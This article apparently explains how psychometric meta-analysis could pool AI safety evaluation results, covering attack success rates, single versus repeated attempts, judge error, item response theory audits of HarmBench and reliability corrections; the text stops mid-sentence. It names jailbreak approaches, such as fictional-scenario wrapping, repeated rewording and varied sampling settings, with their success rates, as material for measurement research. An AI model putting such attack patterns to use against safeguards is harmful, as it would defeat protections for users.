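# Psychometric meta-analysis of AI safety evaluation results

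## What safety evaluations report and what psychometric meta-analysis does

Psychometric meta-analysis is a statistical method for combining the results of many studies of one question. Like any meta-analysis, it averages the results and measures how much they differ. Its distinctive step is to correct the results for flaws in measurement, such as a noisy test or an unusually uniform sample, so that differences caused by those flaws are not mistaken for real ones. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter developed it in the 1970s for research on employment tests.

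AI safety evaluations test what harmful things an AI model can do and how it tends to behave. Companies, government institutes and academic groups publish many of them, using different models, prompts and scoring rules, and the numbers often disagree. How much psychometric meta-analysis, a method from personnel psychology, can help resolve these disagreements depends on the kind of numbers reported.

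### Scores, attack rates and trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of items (prompts or tasks) with a rule for scoring the responses. The score is usually the share of items that a model answered correctly or handled safely. HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, combines five benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, retrieved the suite's scores in November 2025. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, GPT-5 scored 0.98 out of 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok-4 0.40. On SimpleSafetyTests, another benchmark in the suite, they scored 1.00, 0.97 and 0.92 respectively. The three models therefore appear much more alike on SimpleSafetyTests than on HarmBench.

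Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs try to get a model to produce output that it should refuse. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the observed rate from its estimand, the quantity that the rate is meant to estimate. For an attack success rate, the estimand is the probability of success over a specified population of harmful requests, under specified conditions, with success defined as an ideal judge would define it. If one attack succeeds 65% of the time on a system and another 40%, those rates describe what happened in the test. The claim that the first attack is better is an inference about estimands, and it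 can be wrong even when the rates are calculated correctly. Real judges can be far from ideal. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks written in languages with little training data, the mean success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching and 2.7% under a language-model judge.

Trials with human participants measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main outcome was whether participants completed the three core steps. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%),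 compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

### Capability and propensity

These numbers can measure either of two properties of a model. One is its dangerous capabilities, the harmful things it can do, or help a person do, when testers fully draw out its ability. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of expert knowledge about work with viruses, measures one such capability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores on this test of 22.0% for human experts and 40.7% for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

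A propensity is how often a model behaves in a given way under stated conditions, regardless of what it is able to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* also includes a propensity, the tendency of a model to state things that contradict what it has learned. A knowledge test would miss this problem because the model has the knowledge but gives a false answer anyway.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the reason for measuring both capability and propensity. Some hazards require a capability, and the likelihood of harm then depends on the system's propensity to use it. Capability and propensity need not rise together. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity scores with their ratings on LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, and found them largely unrelated. An average of capability and propensity scores would therefore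 describe neither. Attack success rates are hard to assign to either category, because a successful attack usually requires the model both to comply and to know how to do the task. When a model refuses, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the task.

### Effect sizes, sampling error and weights

The statistician Gene Glass coined the word "meta-analysis" in 1976. A meta-analyst takes one number from each study, the effect size, and puts these numbers on a common scale. A natural choice for the laboratory trial is the risk ratio of 0.79, which is the completion rate with language models divided by the rate without them. The usual effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation for studies that compare two groups on a graded scale, and a correlation for studies that relate two measures. Most published safety results are simple rates.

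Every effect size contains sampling error, the random difference between a sample and the population it stands for. This error can be large, as in the trial, where one more person finishing in the language-model group would have raised the ratio to 0.99 and two more would have raised it to 1.18. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting completion to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

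For a rate p from n independent attempts, the variance due to sampling error is p(1 − p)/n. Suppose two red-team tests of the same model find success rates of 30% on 100 attempts and 20% on 900. Their standard errors, the square roots of those variances, are 4.6 and 1.3 percentage points. A plain average of the two rates is 25%. Most meta-analysts instead weight each result by its precision (one divided by its variance), which gives 20.8%, much closer to the larger test's rate. Hunter and Schmidt weight by sample size, which gives 21.0%.

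Weighting helps only with sampling error. If the judge in both tests counts harmless answers as harmful, the result from 900 attempts will be as biased as the result from 100.

### True scores and random errors

The corrections that set psychometric meta-analysis apart come from classical test theory, a model of measurement from early twentieth-century psychology. Its basic equation is

X = T + E,

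where X is the observed score, T the true score and E random error. The true score is the average that would result from endless repetitions of the same measurement. If a model would refuse 90% of harmful requests on average over endless repetitions, and refuses 92% in one test, the error in that test is 2 points.

The theory assumes that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores and to the errors in other measurements. The variance of observed scores is therefore the variance of true scores plus the variance of errors. Reliability is the share of observed variance that comes from true scores. An analyst who can estimate reliability can work out how much random error has weakened a correlation and correct for it.

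The assumption that errors are unrelated to true scores follows almost directly from defining the true score as an average, but the assumption that errors on separate measurements are unrelated to each other may not hold. For example, if two safety benchmarks use the same language model as judge, and that judge is lenient toward one model's writing style, that model's score rises on both benchmarks. An analyst who treats the leniency as independent error will then overestimate the link between the benchmarks.

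"True" here also means only true to the procedure, which may have little to do with the attribute the test is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, describes a coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial site. Its scores barely change from run to run, but the highest-scoring models are the ones that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. That memorization is part of T in the equation, so correcting for random error will not remove it.

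### Employment tests and the dispute over situations

From about 1925 into the 1970s, industrial psychologists believed that an employment test might predict job performance in one firm but not in another, even where the jobs looked identical. They called this situational specificity. *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011) recounts that they attributed it to subtle differences between workplaces that job analysis could not detect, and that employers had to pay for a new validation study in each setting. Reviewers kept finding that about half the studies of a question showed an effect and half did not. By 1975, the methodologist Lee Cronbach had concluded that psychology could not build cumulative knowledge.

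Schmidt and Hunter met at Michigan State University. According to the memorial biography *Frank L. Schmidt*, Schmidt's dissertation had already made him suspect that psychologists routinely read more into their data than was there. In 1977 the two proposed that the conflict might be mostly artifact. The studies were small, so sampling error was large, and supervisors' ratings of performance were unreliable. Firms could also rate only the applicants they had hired, who differ less from one another than the full pool of applicants does. This usually lowers the correlation between test and performance, though how to correct for it is still disputed. Schmidt, Law and colleagues (1993) later wrote in *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* that, in the strong form of the 1977 hypothesis, no variation between settings might remain if researchers could control or correct for every artifact.

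*Detecting and Correcting the Lies That Data Tell* (Schmidt, 2010) analyzes real data from sixteen organizations that had compared scores on the same test of decision making with supervisors' ratings. The samples ran from 24 to 534 people and the correlations from 0.02 to 0.39. Eight of the correlations were statistically significant. The sampling variance of a correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)²/(N − 1), where ρ is the correlation in the population and N is the sample size. With the mean correlation of 0.20 and the average sample of 156, this is 0.00594. The observed variance, weighted by sample size, is 0.00608. Sampling error alone therefore accounts for 98% of the observed variance, so the split in significance is little evidence that there are two types of organization. Correcting for the unreliability of the test and the ratings then raises the mean correlation from 0.20 to 0.32.

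Larger collections of studies gave similar results. In 425 studies of the US Department of Labor's aptitude battery, sampling error accounted for most of the variation in validity. I think the best evidence is of a different kind, though.

If differences between workplaces caused the variation, repeated small studies in one workplace should agree. Schmidt and colleagues describe two analyses that checked this. The results varied about as much within one workplace as they usually did across workplaces.

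By 1987 researchers had completed more than 200 meta-analyses of selection procedures, and in the early 1990s they applied the method to personality and integrity tests. Correction did not always remove the variation in validity. The validity of interviews still varied, which led researchers to study how structured the interviews were. The validity of intelligence tests rises with the complexity of the job, from 0.39 to 0.73 in the estimates Schmidt cites.

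According to Schmidt and colleagues, most of the field accepted by 1993 that the validity of cognitive tests carries over to new settings, but fewer accepted that all the variation in validity was artifact. Refinements to the method had raised the average share of variation explained by artifacts from 70% to 82%. Schmidt and colleagues attributed the rest to artifacts they could not correct, though a sceptic could still attribute it to small but real differences between workplaces. Much of this history comes from Schmidt and his co-authors, who took a side in the debate.

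### The same hope for AI safety

The hope for AI is that some of the conflict between safety results is also an artifact of short tests, noisy judges and narrow selections of models. There are grounds for this hope. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that leaderboard scores contain a substantial but unknown amount of measurement noise. Industrial psychology was in a similar position before 1977.

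The analogy is also weaker because Schmidt's 16 organizations all used the same test and the same kind of rating, while safety evaluators mostly do not share their measures. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for testing dangerous capabilities, describes existing results as separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile. For example, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models averaged 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 0.051 for novices without them, but the laboratory trial found no significant difference in completion. The trial had only nine completions, so sampling error could hide a sizeable effect. But answering questions about viruses and keeping cells alive for weeks are different tasks, and the true effects may well differ. Sampling error also cannot explain a success rate that falls from 96.0% to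 2.7% when the judge changes.

Random measurement error pulls a correlation toward zero, so the classical correction has a known direction. The correction for an attack success rate has no fixed direction, because a judge's mistakes raise the rate if it more often flags harmless answers and lower the rate if it more often passes harmful ones.

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full Hunter–Schmidt analysis of AI safety evaluations. Searches of preprints and the wider web found none, though they could have missed a study under another name. Some studies already use parts of the method. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) is an ordinary meta-analysis of persuasion experiments, and *AutoSynthesis* (2026) automates a random-effects analysis of the same subject. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates how well models' relative safety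 scores would hold up if the benchmark or the software around the model changed. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes an attenuation analysis, but only within a single study.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes individual items from eight benchmarks, using statistical models that jointly estimate each AI system's standing and each item's difficulty. It covers 192 language models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute presents it as the largest psychometric analysis of language-model safety evaluations to date. It does not take effect sizes from separate studies, correct them for reliability and range restriction, and estimate how much true variation remains.

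## When two evaluation results estimate the same quantity

Correcting a result for measurement error brings it closer to the quantity it estimates. If two results estimate different quantities, correcting them does not make them more comparable. An analyst therefore has to work out what each result estimates before pooling them.

Most safety results come on the same scale, which makes them look easier to combine than they are. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses in one of two categories, such as harmful or harmless. Only 38% grounded their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Two benchmarks can both give a failure rate of 30% while counting quite different events as failures.

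### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose more patients survive on a new treatment than on the standard one, but the researchers measured survival at two years for the new treatment and at three years for the standard one. This result wouldn't support the claim that the new treatment is better. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it would only give more precise estimates of two quantities that aren't comparable.

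The same goes for a comparison of two attack success rates. The probability behind each rate has no value until somebody fixes the success criteria, the distribution of harmful goals (what attackers are trying to get, and how often they try for each thing) and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can spend. For a single attempt at each goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1],

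where P is a request drawn at random from the distribution of goals, R is the system's response under the stated conditions, and s equals 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two observed rates is meaningful if it meets two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the estimands behind the rates. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good measurement of its own estimand.

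Measurement validity can fail when a test uses a judge in place of the success criteria, because the judge's errors need their own correction. It can also fail when the test uses a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that another group had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. That group had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on these requests without any attack, which would suggest that the models were very unsafe. But one of the requests asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work, and no reasonable reading of the policies forbids an answer. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one called for a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something forbidden.

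Two evaluation results may not be comparable even if they come from the same procedure. If a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's items, its score no longer measures the same thing as the old version's score. Comparable results can also come from different procedures. For example, a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs different prompts for each language but the same definition of toxic speech.

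The second requirement is stricter than necessary for a simple ranking. If a judge makes the same errors at the same rates on two systems, both success rates will be wrong, but the safer system will still tend to rank higher as long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones. These errors matter more for pooling, because an average of biased rates is also biased, and an analyst who combines results from several judges has no reason to expect their errors to cancel.

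### One attempt or many

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that succeed. In practice, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, it usually means the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves, and researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

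1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.05 and K = 20, the probability that every attempt fails is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The probability of at least one success is therefore about 64%, compared with 5% for a single attempt, although the model and the attack are the same. The 5% figure describes the risk from someone who tries once, and the 64% figure describes the risk from someone who tries 20 times and can recognize a success.

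A success rate based on many attempts per request is not comparable to one based on a single attempt. In one study, researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack, which varied the model's settings, and 31% for an existing attack, which altered the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues noticed that the 89% was based on 392 responses to each request, with a scoring program picking the most promising one, while the 31% was based on a single response. A request that succeeds on only 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

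They then ran their own experiment on two Llama 2 models from Meta, sampling 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% except under the settings that made responses most random. The rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the responses became more varied. Much of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from counting a request as a success if any attempt succeeded.

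The formula assumes that every request has the same p. Real requests differ, and their average p doesn't determine the result over many attempts, so one rate can rise while the other stays flat. The table shows three ways requests could produce the same 5%.

| How success varies across requests | One attempt | Any success in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 64% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time and half never do | 5% | 44% |
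| One in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do | 5% | 5% |

In the Llama 2 experiment, the more random settings raised the chance of success from almost zero to a small value for many requests and lowered it for many others. The average chance hardly changed, but more requests now had some chance, and many of them succeeded within 49 attempts.

An analyst therefore can't convert a published single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate from the average alone. Records of the attempts at each request make a conversion possible. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each request its own success probability and assume that these probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here u and v. The expected share of requests with at least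 one success in K attempts is then

1 − B(u, v + K)/B(u, v),

where B is the beta function. With u = 0.1 and v = 1.9, the single-attempt rate is still 5%, and the rate for 20 attempts is 23%. The method estimates u and v from a small number of attempts per request and extrapolates to a large number. This will work only as well as the beta curve describes the requests that hardly ever succeed, and a few attempts reveal little about those.

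Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that researchers frequently define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. They consider many mismatches infeasible to repair afterwards without very detailed logs, and they ran new experiments because the logs they had were not enough. A meta-analyst will therefore have to leave some published rates out of the pool because nobody can tell what they estimate.

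The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open-weight model. One wraps the request in a fictional scenario and the other repeatedly rewords it. Rewording had the higher success rate, 64% to 32%, when it was allowed up to 25 responses per goal and the fictional scenario was allowed one. When each was allowed at most five, the fictional scenario led by 66% to 16%. The researchers had also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. In another experiment, they gave a Llama 2 model 50 harmful requests without using any attack. Their language-model judge marked no responses as successful when they sampled one per request, but when they sampled 100 per request, it marked at least one as successful for half of the requests.

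### When a success has to repeat

Some researchers do the opposite and count a success only if every attempt succeeds. If a given request succeeds with probability p, k successes in a row have probability p^k, so the rate can only fall as k grows. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) applied this rule to four published attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They report that success rates can drop by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt must succeed more than once. In their main comparison, moving from one check to ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge, and the order of the attacks stayed the same.

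The drop came from judges that changed their verdicts, not from attacks that work only some of the time. When Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge, the rates did not fall at all between one check and ten. In the paper's example, a judge always labels seven of ten responses harmful and labels the other three harmful half the time. A single check gives a rate of 85% on average, but can give anything from 70% to 100%. Counting only the responses labeled harmful on all ten checks almost always gives 70%.

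The stricter rule, which requires ten harmful verdicts in a row, is also biased, so Monteuuis and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that published rates are inflated. A judge that recognizes a truly harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time, so the rule would discard many real successes. The single-check and ten-check rates are better treated as different estimands, and a meta-analyst who mixes them will find variation between studies that doesn't come from the models. The size of the drop between the two rates is also uncertain, because the researchers mention a set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. With ten prompts, a single changed verdict moves the rate by ten percentage points.

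### Whether tests with similar names measure one attribute

Two studies that allow the same number of attempts and use good judges may still use different benchmarks, and then a meta-analyst needs some reason to think that both benchmarks measure the same attribute. A shared label is weak evidence of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly. Correlations between benchmarks of the same safety concept were often weak. Capability benchmarks had a different problem. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark, for example, often agreed as well with rankings on benchmarks of other capabilities as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks.

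Some benchmarks also seemed to be in the wrong group. BBQ is a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, but the models' ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. A meta-analyst who pooled BBQ accuracy with other bias scores might be averaging bias with reasoning ability.

Correlations may be weak because one of the benchmarks is bad, or because both are good measures of different things that share a name. Desai and colleagues also used judgment in grouping a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" with a "content safety dataset" under safety detection, and another team might have separated them. Random error in the scores lowers correlations too, but this effect can be corrected for.

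*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audited the HELM Safety suite to test whether it measures a single attribute, which the paper calls harmful refusal: a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests. Four of the suite's five datasets could plausibly measure it. On three of those four, the average pass rate across models was between 0.92 and 0.94. Nearly every model passed nearly every item, so the results varied too little to show how the models differ. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67, was usable.

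The HarmBench data were the results of 81 models on 398 items. Two language models had judged each response on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only when both gave a perfect score. They then fitted models from item response theory. In the basic version with one dimension, the probability that an AI model passes an item is

σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's standing on the attribute, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models with higher and lower standing. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A version with several dimensions gives each AI model several values of θ. If one tendency to refuse lay behind all the responses, a single θ for each model should predict them about as well as several.

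To test this, the researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each version to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the fitted version gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Guessing 67% for every response would score about 0.63. The last column of the table converts each log-loss back into a probability.

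| Version | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, difficulty only | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, with a minimum pass probability for each item | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions, difficulty and discrimination | 0.258 | 77% |

The three dimensions correspond to HarmBench's three item types: direct harmful requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Splitting the items into seven subject areas predicted about equally well, at 0.255. Stewart and colleagues therefore reject a single dimension but do not claim to know the right number. A larger study of eight safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, also found three factors, but they were different ones.

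The gap between 0.470 and 0.258 makes the case look stronger than it is. The version that scored 0.470 includes the difficulty-only version as a special case, so it should fit its training data at least as well. The fit statistics in the audit imply that it fit considerably worse, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. A fairer comparison is with the best one-dimensional version, which scored 0.322. Three dimensions still did better on all five random splits of the data, so the conclusion holds, but the improvement is from 72% to 77%, rather than from 63% to 77%.

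Much of that improvement comes from copyright. Whether a model can reproduce a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text, which has little to do with recognizing danger. A model's standing on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with its standing on requests in context, but its standing on copyright correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items, the log-loss was 0.293 with one dimension and 0.278 with two. Two dimensions still predicted better on every split, but the difference is small enough that an analyst could drop the copyright items and treat the rest as one attribute for many purposes.

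### Items that treat developers' models differently

Stewart and colleagues ran a second check that uses information from outside the responses. If an item measures only harmful refusal, two models with an equal tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass it, whoever built them. Psychologists use the same logic to find exam questions that are unexpectedly hard for one group of students, a phenomenon they call differential item functioning.

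The audit compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. The researchers sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, and compared the two developers' odds of passing each item within each band. They combined the bands into one odds ratio per item, which should be close to 1 if the developer makes no difference. With 398 items, some ratios will be far from 1 by chance, so the researchers simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged a real item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95% of those recorded ratios.

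When the researchers matched models from the two developers on a single overall score, the models differed on 13 items. When they matched the models separately on direct requests, requests in context and copyright, only one item still differed. A second statistical method flagged 17 items with the single score and two with separate scores.

A made-up example shows why flags can disappear. Suppose a test has 100 dangerous requests and 100 copyright items. One developer's model passes 90 of the dangerous requests and 60 of the copyright items, and another's passes 60 and 90. Both score 150, so they are matched on total score, and the copyright items appear to favour the second developer. If models are matched on copyright performance alone, these two are no longer matched and the apparent advantage disappears. On this reading, the 13 flags were a side effect of adding scores for different behaviours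 together.

The audit can't rule out real differences between the developers. The finer scores come from the same items that are under test, so if one company had trained its models hard against reproducing copyrighted text, matching models on their copyright scores would hide the difference. The groups are also small, and models from one company share much of their training, so they are less informative than 32 unrelated models would be. The test detects only differences that remain between models of similar overall standing. It therefore flagged no items in a comparison of closed and open-weight models, although the closed models passed far more items on average (0.776 against 0.507).

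HarmBench scores can still be useful to a meta-analyst. If two groups run all of its items on the same model, with the same judge and the same number of attempts, they are estimating the same quantity, a pass rate over one fixed mixture of requests, and can pool their results. But they can't read the pooled score as a measure of refusal alone, or combine it freely with scores from a benchmark that has no copyright items.

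### What an average over unlike tests means

Meta-analysts rarely have identical studies to combine, and critics have long accused them of mixing apples and oranges. *When Does It Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis?* repeats the psychologist Robert Rosenthal's well-known reply that combining apples and oranges makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2009) add in *Criticisms of Meta-Analysis* that a meta-analysis usually addresses a broader question than any of its studies, so it can be about fruit, to which both apples and oranges contribute. Because it includes both, it can also test whether they differ, which a study of apples alone can't do.

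Borenstein and colleagues' own examples show the limits of this defence. If a treatment works well for acute symptoms and not at all for chronic ones, the average effect is modest, which is wrong for both kinds of patient. In another invented case, a series of stroke trials enrols steadily healthier patients, and the drug helps less each time. The average risk ratio is 0.67, but a new trial in still healthier patients gives 0.91. That result seems to contradict the average, but an analyst could have predicted it from the trend. They therefore advise analysts to focus on the spread of effects rather than the average when the spread is large.

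In *Meaningless Means* (2022), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson accept averages over studies with identical treatments and measures. They object to averages over studies that differ, because the result depends on which studies researchers happened to run. If most experiments on reminders use blatant ones, the average effect will be large, and if most use subtle ones, it will be small. In their view, neither average measures how well reminders work, because that question has no general answer. *Meta-Analyzing Apples and Oranges* (2020) adds that pooling studies of different variables conflicts with what meta-analytic formulas assume about sampling error.

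This criticism applies closely to attack success rates. Suppose ten groups test the model that gives 5% on one attempt and 64% on twenty. If five groups allow one attempt and five allow twenty, the average is about 35%. If eight allow one and two allow twenty, it is about 17%. The difference comes entirely from how many attempts the groups chose to allow. Adding more groups would narrow the confidence interval, but the average still would not describe anything a user or an attacker would encounter.

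Pooling unlike results is defensible when the analyst decides what the mix should contain before collecting them. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example involving different kinds of harm. Comparing a model's success rates for adult content and for crime is usually meaningless, since one set of prompts may be harder to refuse than the other. The comparison becomes reasonable if each set reflects the requests that real users send, because the rates then measure how often the system misbehaves in each area. Likewise, an average weighted by how common each kind of request is in use estimates the overall rate of harmful responses, however unlike the requests are.

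The choice of weights can matter more than the scores. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of how often the relevant situations arise in practice, and found that systems with similar benchmark scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk. But reliable figures for how often people make dangerous requests are hard to get. Without them, an average over unlike safety tests mostly reflects what evaluators chose to test, and the differences between the tests are more informative.

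## Reliability and the correction for attenuation

Researchers can check whether two safety benchmarks measure the same attribute by correlating models' scores on them. Random error in either benchmark weakens that correlation, an effect psychologists call attenuation. Charles Spearman published a correction for it in 1904, and Hunter and Schmidt built his correction into their method of meta-analysis.

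### Deriving the correction

Call the two observed scores X = T + E and Y = U + F, where T and U are the true scores and E and F are the random errors. The covariance of X and Y, which measures how far they rise and fall together, has four parts:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(T, U) + Cov(T, F) + Cov(E, U) + Cov(E, F).

Classical test theory assumes that errors are unrelated to true scores and to each other, so the last three parts are zero. The observed scores therefore have the same covariance as the true scores. But a correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and random error makes the standard deviations larger. The reliability of X is Rel(X) = Var(T)/Var(X), so the standard deviation of T is √Rel(X) times that of X. The same holds for U and Y. This gives

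observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rel(X) × Rel(Y)),

and Spearman's correction solves for the true correlation:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(Rel(X) × Rel(Y)).

Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.60. The divisor is √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.648, and the corrected correlation is about 0.65.

The correction removes a bias but adds no information. If the observed correlation of 0.42 comes from 50 models, its standard error is about (1 − 0.42²)/√49, or 0.118, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.65. Dividing the correlation and its interval by 0.648 raises the standard error to 0.182 and gives an interval from 0.29 to 1.00. The estimate is 3.6 standard errors from zero both before and after the correction. Even the wider interval is too narrow if the reliabilities are uncertain. If both reliabilities were 0.10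 lower, the corrected correlation would be 0.77, and if both were 0.10 higher, it would be 0.56.

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* lists cautions from the psychologist Paul Muchinsky. Corrected correlations are not directly comparable with uncorrected ones, are not suitable for significance tests, and are no substitute for precise measurement. They can help show whether a correlation is low because the measures are noisy or because the two attributes are hardly related. Correcting for the reliabilities above raises a correlation of 0.05 to only 0.08. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for a correlation near zero, unless the measures are far noisier than these. It is a better explanation for some of the moderate correlations that Desai and colleagues found between benchmarks of the same safety concept.

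### What random error does to each effect size

Attenuation affects only some of the numbers that a meta-analyst might pool.

| Effect size | Effect of random error | Classical correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Shrinks it toward zero | Divide by √(Rel(X) × Rel(Y)) |
| Standardized difference between two groups | Shrinks it toward zero | Divide by √Rel(Y), where Y is the outcome |
| Regression slope, with error in the predictor | Shrinks it toward zero | Divide by Rel(X), where X is the predictor |
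| Regression slope, with error only in the outcome | No bias, less precision | None |
| Average of a continuous score, or a difference between two averages | No bias, less precision | None |

A hypothetical trial that grades participants' laboratory plans from 0 to 100 illustrates the correction for a standardized difference. Access to a model raises the average grade by 10 points, and the true standard deviation within each group is 20, so the true standardized difference is 0.50. If the grades have a reliability of 0.64, their observed standard deviation is 20/√0.64, or 25, and the observed standardized difference is 0.40. Dividing 0.40 by √0.64 restores the true value of 0.50. The raw difference of 10 points needs no correction, because random errors in the grades average out within each group.

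Most published safety results are averages or rates, so the classical correction often doesn't apply. Misclassified responses do bias a rate, but they need a different correction because errors on a yes-or-no outcome depend on the true answer. If a response is harmful, the judge's only possible error is to call it harmless, and vice versa.

Spearman's correction is useful for questions about relationships, such as whether scores on different benchmarks correlate, whether refusal rates rise with model size, or whether a test score predicts incidents after release. It also applies to trials that report standardized differences. In each case the analyst needs a reliability coefficient, and it is often unclear which one is appropriate.

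### Sources of error in a benchmark score

The simplest way to estimate reliability is to run a whole benchmark twice and correlate the two sets of scores. Another is to split the items in half and correlate models' scores on the two halves. A half-length test is noisier than the full one, so the analyst adjusts the result with the Spearman–Brown formula. If a test has reliability ρ, a test K times as long has reliability

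Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives the example of a 50-item benchmark whose reliability of 0.80 would rise to 0.89 with 100 items and 0.94 with 200.

These two methods measure different sources of error. Running the same items again captures the randomness in a model's answers, while splitting the test also captures the variation that comes from which items the benchmark happens to contain. Neither captures error from the choice of judge, the wording of the prompts or the test software if those stay the same throughout.

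*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an experiment in which formatting choices alone changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In another experiment it cites, differences in computing infrastructure changed results by up to nine points, even with the models' temperature set to zero.

Adding items to a benchmark reduces errors that vary from item to item, but not an error that affects every item, such as a judge's leniency toward one model. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, argues that reliability is generally not a concern for benchmarks, because they can have far more items than a human could sit through, and measurement error becomes vanishingly small on a long enough test. This argument holds only for errors that vary from item to item. In Messing's simulations,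 the usual confidence intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the number of items grew, because the intervals narrowed while the errors due to wording and judge stayed the same size.

### Generalizability theory

Classical test theory puts every kind of error into the single term E. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides it up. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, treat it as one of three main frameworks for reliability, alongside classical test theory and item response theory. If every judge scores every model's response to every item, the variance of a single verdict is

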